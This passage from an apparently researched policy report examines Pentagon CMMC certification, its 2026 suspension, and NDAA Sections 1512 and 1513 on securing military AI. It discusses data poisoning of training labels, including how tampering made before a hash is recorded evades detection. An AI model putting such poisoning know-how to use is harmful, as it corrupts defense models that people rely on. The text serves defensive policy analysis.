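In *War Department Changes Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification Requirements*, Lopez (2026) quotes Davies as saying that CMMC was creating "prohibitive compliance costs," especially for small businesses. Suppliers had complained of this for months. Some told Reuters that compliance was costing them hundreds of thousands of dollars and that they were reconsidering defense work (CNA, 2026).

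The Small Business Administration estimates that a small firm's costs can reach about $593,800 per certification if it needs a third-party assessment and about $388,600 if it can assess itself, according to Troutman Pepper Locke (2026). If the two groups of firms are otherwise similar, ending outside assessment would save a firm about $205,000, or 35 percent. The other costs would remain because the firm would still have to meet the 110 requirements. The actual saving could be smaller, since firms that need outside assessment may also handle more sensitive data on more complicated systems.

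Lattie told the House subcommittee that SmartCert had been quoted just under $200,000 for a Level 2 assessment, including preparation, the assessor's fee and any necessary fixes. That is nearly $40,000 per employee. The total is well below the government's estimate but still very large for a company of that size. It combines the assessor's fee with the cost of fixes, many of which SmartCert would have to pay for even without CMMC if it handles CUI.

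The Cyber AB points out that about 80 percent of the assessment companies are small businesses that met the same 110 requirements. But these companies already employ people who understand the standard, and they can treat the expense as the price of entering a market. The Cyber AB's own experience better supports the Pentagon's complaint. It hired an outside provider because meeting the requirements on its own would have been extremely difficult, and it calls its Microsoft licenses extremely expensive.

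The organization also agrees with critics that much of the paperwork does little for security. It spent a lot of time on exercises done only to satisfy an assessor, and on wording its policies to match the standard. A reform could cut such work while keeping independent checks.

The shortage of assessors is a better argument for delay than for abandoning the assessments. Davies said there were too few assessors to do all the necessary evaluations by November. The Cyber AB's figures imply that each assessment company had issued about 18 certificates on average, or roughly one a month since early 2025. The companies may have been working slowly, or few contractors may have asked for assessments yet. The Cyber AB expected enough capacity only by the end of 2028, when the original rollout was due to finish. Suppliers also reported long waits for audits, which further suggests that November was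 too early.

Davies also objected that CMMC gives only a "point-in-time check" when contractors need continuous security. This is at least as true of the self-assessments the Pentagon kept as of outside assessments, so removing the outside ones does not solve the problem of infrequent checks.

Prime contractors may keep some of the checks going by still requiring certification from their subcontractors. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) describes a summer 2026 survey by Redspin, a company that employs CMMC assessors. About 78 percent of the contractors surveyed were still working toward certification or already had it. Among prime contractors, 23.3 percent said they were relaxing the Phase 2 requirements for their subcontractors and 39.5 percent had not decided, which leaves about 37 percent who presumably still wanted certificates. These figures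 are rough, because the prime contractor percentages would fit a sample as small as 43 and companies that answer an assessor's survey may be unusually keen on assessment.

On the available evidence, the Pentagon had good reason to postpone the November deadline, but it has not shown that it can learn what it needs to know from contractors' self-assessments. Davies acknowledged that assessors were asking how the government would prove that contractors follow its rules, and said, "This is still something that we need to resolve for."

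### Which data deserves the protection

The task force is reportedly interested in CUI marking, which is directly relevant to training data. Witnesses at the November hearing complained that the government marks information inconsistently, so companies may have to secure an entire package of data because a small part is sensitive. Allison Giddens, who co-owns a precision manufacturer in Georgia, said she could not easily remove the sensitive parts of an engineering drawing before sending it to a specialist such as a heat-treatment shop, which needed the details to do its work.

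Training sets can be easier to divide than drawings. A prime contractor can send a labeling company 500 images without telling it which sensor took them or what the finished model will do. But if each batch looks harmless by itself, an official may decide that none of it is CUI, and the labels will get little protection. Changing labels can damage a model even when they reveal almost nothing, so a marking system based on secrecy will undervalue them.

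The chief information officer's office reported that respondents wanted standard guidance on common types of data. The Pentagon could use such guidance to state whether labels, simulated examples and test sets made for a military model count as CUI, so that labeling companies would not have to decide for themselves. But guidance meant to reduce the number of companies with CUI could exclude from CUI the material that small suppliers hold for AI projects.

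Lattie and Dave Dimlich, president of the technology reseller SD3IT, proposed that suppliers work with sensitive information inside secure online environments instead of building their own. This would suit data labeling because annotators could work on a single protected copy, and the operator could save every version of the labels and record who changed them. A five-person company is unlikely to keep such records on its own. But an intruder who took over the operator's administrator account might be able to alter many companies' labels at once.

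### What an outside assessor could have found

An outside assessor would have helped mainly by identifying weaknesses that make tampering easier. The Cyber AB ranks multifactor authentication as the most valuable required control, followed by access limits, logging and prompt software fixes. At a labeling company, a careful assessor might find that annotators log in with only a password, that a former employee's account still works, or that a program for loading images can also overwrite finished labels. The company's own staff might overlook such problems or prefer not to report them.

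The benefit depends on how many contractors claim protections that they do not have. In the earlier hypothetical example, an attack has a one-half chance of meeting each of the five conditions, and strong access controls cut the chance to one-tenth for the first two. Suppose every contractor claims to have strong controls but a share f of them do not. An attack on a randomly chosen contractor then succeeds with probability

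(1/8) × [f × 1/4 + (1 − f) × 1/100].

If 20 percent of contractors' compliance claims are false, about 1 attack in 140 succeeds, and 86 percent of the successful attacks are on contractors with false claims. If outside assessors reduced the false claims to 5 percent, about 1 attack in 360 would succeed. The percentages are invented, but they illustrate how checking could prevent more than half of the successful attacks without adding any requirements. The benefit would be greater if intruders looked for weak contractors instead of choosing at random.

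An assessor would be much less likely to find tampering that had already happened. The standard does not require comparing the labels with an approved copy, so the assessor has no reason to ask for this, and reading the label table would not show which entries somebody had changed.

A compliance assessment also doesn't search for intruders. An assessor who visited during the year-long intrusion in CISA's 2022 case might have noticed the office-machine account that could open other people's mailboxes, or checked a sample of other accounts and found nothing wrong. A certificate issued then would have been accurate about most of the organization's controls, even though the intruders were still on its network.

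The three-year gap between Level 2 self-assessments limits the protection further. A contractor that retrains a model every six months, as Maven's developers did, produces six versions in that time, and an intruder who arrived soon after the first assessment could affect most of them. Security can also weaken between assessments. The Cyber AB warns that new equipment, software or cloud services can change the boundary of an assessed system or open an unmonitored route into it.

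The government-led assessments that survived the suspension could protect training data more than their small number suggests, if the Pentagon chose the right contractors to assess. The Cyber AB says the government could not build a force large enough to inspect the whole industry, but a much smaller one could inspect the few companies that label data for many models. The National Law Review notes that program managers may still require additional protections where law and regulation allow. The office that pays for a labeling contract could therefore ask the company to keep an approved copy of the labels where its administrators cannot access it, and ask the government's assessors to compare a sample of the working labels with that copy.

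## The 2025 law on securing military AI and its data

A contractor can meet every current Pentagon security requirement for unclassified data without checking whether someone has altered a training label. Congress began to address this gap in the annual defense policy law for fiscal year 2026, enacted on December 18, 2025. Section 1512 requires the Pentagon to adopt a security policy for the AI used in national defense. Section 1513 requires it to develop security rules for the companies that build, store or host AI for it, and lists data poisoning among the risks to cover. Neither section directly requires contractors to do anything until the Pentagon acts.

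### What Section 1513 protects and whom it binds

*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), reproduced in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, requires the secretary of defense to develop a framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for military AI. The framework must address data poisoning in the supply chain, adversarial tampering with AI systems, and the theft or accidental exposure of systems and data. The Pentagon must then amend its purchasing regulations, "or take other similar action," to require contractors to follow the framework.

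The law covers any AI system the Pentagon acquires, along with the components involved in developing and deploying it. It lists source code, the trained model's parameters, the data used in development and the software for evaluating whether the system is trustworthy among these components. Current contract rules give a set of data labels strong protection only if it counts as controlled unclassified information (CUI). Section 1513 covers any labels used to develop a military model, even if they reveal nothing secret. It would probably also cover a simulator that generates training examples, since its list of components is not exhaustive.

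The rules will bind any company that has "a contract or other agreement" with the Defense Department to develop, deploy, store or host this technology. That list doesn't include labeling, but if labels are part of the technology, making them is arguably part of developing it. A company that labels images directly for NGA would therefore probably be covered.

It is less clear whether the framework covers subcontractors. Their agreements are normally with the prime contractor, so a literal reading of the definition excludes them. The Pentagon could solve this by requiring prime contractors to pass the rules down to subcontractors. The Department of War says CMMC does this for the information that subcontractors receive. Without such a requirement, a small supplier could label the data for a model and have no duty under the framework to protect the labels from changes.

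The words "other agreement" raise a different problem, because the Pentagon buys some of its AI through "other transaction" agreements, which mostly fall outside the normal purchasing regulations. Amending those regulations would not automatically change these agreements, so the Pentagon would also have to write the rules into them.

The framework must also address insider threats, but that item refers to the Defense Department's own workforce. A contractor that unknowingly hired a North Korean IT worker would have to fall under another heading, such as supply chain risk.

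### Stronger protection for some systems

The law requires protection in proportion to the risk that theft or tampering would pose to national security or foreign policy, but it does not set a fixed number of security levels. The framework must prioritize the most highly capable AI systems that may most interest attackers. Its strictest requirements must provide protection similar to that given to national security systems, which are federal systems used for purposes such as intelligence, commanding forces and operating weapons.

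That comparison could make a large difference to how contractors protect training data. The controls for national security systems come from the full SP 800-53 catalogue, which includes SI-7, a control on detecting unauthorized changes. NIST left SI-7 out of the contractors' standard. A contractor in the top tier might therefore have to check its label tables against an approved version, though "similar" protection need not include every control.

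It is also uncertain which models would be in the top tier, because the law does not define "highly capable." The phrase most naturally describes large general-purpose models, whose parameters a foreign intelligence service would want to steal. A launch classifier may be a small, single-purpose program, and a copy might be of little use to anyone without the same satellites. Tampering with it could still do more harm than tampering with a language model that drafts reports. The requirement for proportionate security gives the Pentagon grounds to protect the classifier strongly, but officials who ranked systems by general capability could easily place it in too low a tier.

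Under the law, the extra requirements for the top tier should preferably suit all of the department's software, with AI-specific parts allowed where needed. Contractors would then not have to run two separate security programs. But unless the Pentagon adds those parts, the requirements could repeat a weakness of CMMC Level 3, which requires contractors to verify essential software but not tables of labels.

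### Weighing security against speed

The Pentagon must weigh the security benefits of each set of requirements against the drawbacks of slowing AI development and deployment. It must also fit the rules, as far as practicable, to the particular technology and to the task a company performs. Congress had reason to worry about delay, since many of the act's nearly two dozen AI provisions focus on speeding up adoption, according to a commentary by Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold.

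For training data, this balance favors some protections much more than others. Suppose a labeling company holds 100,000 images of 5 megabytes each. A computer that processes 500 megabytes a second could hash the whole set in about 17 minutes. An expert who needed a minute per label would take about 1,670 hours, or 42 working weeks, to recheck them all. Requiring companies to hash the data before each training run would therefore cause little delay, but making them recheck every label could hold up each new version for months.

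Because the law requires rules to fit the task, they could avoid this problem by requiring full rechecking against an independent record only for rare and important examples, such as the launches in a missile-warning dataset.

Officials may also weigh the two sides unevenly, because a program manager can measure a three-month delay but not the harm from a poisoning attack that did not happen.

### What hashes and signatures can prove

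The law requires the Pentagon to draw on existing reference documents where feasible. The obvious source for the framework's rules on data is the 2025 guidance on AI data security from NSA and its partner agencies, which deals directly with the data that SP 800-171 neglects. The guidance is voluntary for contractors.

A simplified example shows what the recommended hashes and signatures can prove. A supplier has a file of six infrared tracks, and tracks 2 and 5 are real launches. Instead of a real hash, the supplier uses the sum of the numbers of the tracks labeled "launch," which is 2 + 5 = 7 for the correct file. An intruder then relabels track 5 as a wildfire, which changes the sum to 2. Checking the file against the recorded sum reveals the change only if the supplier recorded the sum before the relabeling.

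| When the intruder changes track 5 | Code the supplier recorded | Code at every later check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the supplier records the code | 7 | 2 | The codes differ, so the check fails |
| Before the supplier records the code | 2 | 2 | The codes match, so the check passes |

More frequent checks would not help in the second case, because the supplier recorded the code for the wrong file.

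The simple code would also fail to detect an intruder who labeled tracks 3 and 4 as the launches instead, because the sum would still be 7. Real hashes avoid this weakness. SHA-256, a widely used hash function, produces a 256-bit code, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with the same code.

A digital signature protects the hash itself. If the supplier stored the file and its hash on the same server, an intruder could alter the file and replace the hash with a new one. The supplier therefore signs the hash with a secret key, and the prime contractor checks the signature with the matching public key. Without the secret key, the intruder cannot produce a valid signature for the altered file. But if the file was altered before the supplier signed its hash, the signature proves only that the supplier approved the file, not that track 5 was a wildfire.

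A contractor that signs and keeps every revision can also list the differences between one revision and the next. If annotators corrected 40 labels in a set of 100,000 and an intruder changed eight others, a reviewer would have to examine 48 labels, few enough to check before each training run. The first signed version has no earlier version to compare it with, so someone still has to check it against other evidence, such as radar records. Under a contract rule that required hashes but not this first check, the supplier in the example would be fully compliant even though its file was wrong.

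### The plan to build on CMMC

Section 1513 directs the Pentagon to implement the framework, "to the maximum extent feasible," as an extension of its existing cybersecurity frameworks, including CMMC. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) treats the extension as a firm requirement despite that qualifier. The qualifier became important in July 2026, when the Pentagon suspended the next phase of CMMC. If extending CMMC is no longer feasible, the Pentagon still has to develop the framework and make contractors follow it, but it could do so through a separate contract clause.

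The suspension weakens the top tier most because it rules out Level 3, the natural starting point for companies facing the most capable attackers. For now, the Pentagon would be extending a program whose two usable levels both rely on self-assessment. A contractor could report that it verifies its training data, and in most cases no outsider would check.

On September 3, John Tenaglia, who directs the Pentagon's contracting policy, issued a memo on the suspension. The memo was a class deviation, an authorized departure from the normal purchasing rules across a whole group of contracts. Washington Technology's *CMMC's Phase 2 suspension locked in with binding regulation* (2026) reports that this turned the suspension from a policy into an enforceable rule. The memo also shows how quickly the Pentagon can change contract terms. A similar memo might count as the "other similar action" that Section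 1513 allows, in which case AI security rules would not have to wait for a full rulemaking.

CMMC was never an ideal basis for rules on poisoning because its scope depends on whether a company holds FCI or CUI, while Section 1513 covers development data of any kind. If the Pentagon only added AI requirements to CMMC, assessors might not check training data labels that nobody had marked as CUI. Clearer CUI marking could widen this gap if it meant that labeling companies no longer had to comply with CMMC.

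Allison Giddens, the manufacturer who testified to Congress in November, proposed letting subcontractors ask the government directly what needs protection and get an answer by a set deadline, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. A labeling company could use the same procedure to find out whether its labels fall under the AI rules.

The suspension seems more likely to delay CMMC than to strengthen it, at least until the Pentagon decides what the program will become. The best argument that it could help is that the Pentagon is rethinking the program anyway, so it could add protection against tampering now instead of later. The Pentagon's chief information officer, Kirsten Davies, wants CMMC to be more dynamic and has cited advanced AI threats as a reason cybersecurity remains critical, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms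 after industry feedback* (2026). But AI and training data do not appear among the task force's questions to industry, as listed in the National Law Review's *Department of Defense Suspends CMMC Phase II Implementation and Seeks Industry Input* (2026). A question about which controls bring meaningful improvements did give companies a chance to raise data integrity.

### Deadlines with no published results

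The Pentagon had to send Congress an update on Section 1513 by June 16, 2026. Crowell & Moring notes that the law sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The update was due almost four weeks before the Pentagon suspended CMMC's next phase, so if it arrived on time, any plan in it to extend CMMC may already be out of date.

The Washington Examiner opinion article *Binders won't stop bullets* confirms that the deadline had passed but does not establish whether Congress received the update. No published copy has been found. This is weak evidence that the Pentagon missed the deadline, because the law requires it to report to the defense committees but not to publish anything. The apparent absence of a draft contract rule is more informative, since agencies normally publish a proposed regulation for comment before making it final.

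Contract rules under Section 1513 could arrive around late 2031 if they take as long as CMMC did. CMMC originated in the defense law for fiscal year 2020, enacted in December 2019, and entered contracts in November 2025. The AI rules could come sooner, because much of the delay in CMMC came from redesigning the program and creating a new assessment industry. The AI framework needs neither if it relies on government assessors.

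Section 1512 has firmer deadlines. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) required the Pentagon to develop and implement a department-wide AI security policy within the same 180 days. The policy must cover threats such as model tampering, supply chain attacks and model serialization attacks, in which someone hides malicious code in the file that stores a trained model. The section also requires standards for testing, auditing and monitoring that protect AI systems against "corruption and unauthorized manipulation," though it does not name data poisoning.

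The Congressional Research Service's *Cyber and Artificial Intelligence Provisions in the FY2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2026) lists data poisoning under Section 1512, but in the enacted text it appears in Section 1513. The difference affects who has to act. A policy under Section 1512 could protect launch tracks in a government ground system, including from contractors' accounts on that system, but would not by itself impose duties on a supplier that kept a copy on its own server.

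Section 1512 also required a review of the Pentagon's AI security and a report to the armed services committees by August 31, 2026. The report must identify gaps in protection against AI-specific threats, so it could show whether the Pentagon checks training data for changes. The Washington Examiner's *The Pentagon is cutting red tape*, written about three weeks before the deadline, connects the report to the CMMC suspension and to a June executive order on AI-enabled cyber defense. According to the article, the administration aims to move faster and cut bureaucracy while keeping real security requirements. Neither the report nor the Section 1512 policy seems to be public.

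Two other parts of the same act could fill some of the gap. Section 1533 creates a team to set standards for testing and securing AI models, according to the Congressional Research Service. Those standards could help testers catch a poisoned model. Section 6601 directs NSA to develop guidance on defending AI against theft or sabotage by foreign states, and Lawfare notes that NSA's AI Security Center is responsible for this work. New guidance could reach contractors before the Section 1513 rules do, but following it would again be voluntary.

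### The next defense bill

The House's cyber subcommittee proposed a reporting program for AI incidents and vulnerabilities in its May 2026 text for the next annual act. The summary in the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* lists no change to the two 2025 sections. The text has its own Sections 1512 and 1513, but these deal with deploying AI models quickly and with policy on autonomous systems. The full House or the Senate could still amend the earlier law elsewhere in their bills.

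The reporting program would help most after someone suspected tampering. Contractors and subcontractors at any tier could report problems in good faith without facing retaliation from the Pentagon for the report. The program would need a way to get logs, system data and model information quickly, which investigators would want in order to trace a model's errors to altered labels. For the most serious problems, the Pentagon would have to confirm that any fixes were in place before it kept using the system.

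The proposed definition of an incident depends mainly on an AI system's behavior, such as whether it causes harm or becomes much less reliable. Eight false labels in a stored dataset would not meet that definition until a model trained on them went wrong or plausibly could have. The separate definition of a vulnerability is more useful here because it covers an exploitable weakness in an AI system "or related component" that could compromise the system's integrity. A contractor could therefore report that too many accounts had write access to its labels before anyone misused that access.

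The House passed its bill by 216 votes to 212 on July 22, 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*. A Senate vote to move toward debating that chamber's own version had failed eight days earlier. On November 17, Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) still described the bill's future as uncertain, with the two chambers yet to agree on a final text and Democrats about to take control of both. Defense Daily's *Kaine* reports that Senator Tim Kaine expects Congress to settle the bill at the same time as defense spending, so the reporting program may have to wait for a budget agreement unrelated to AI.
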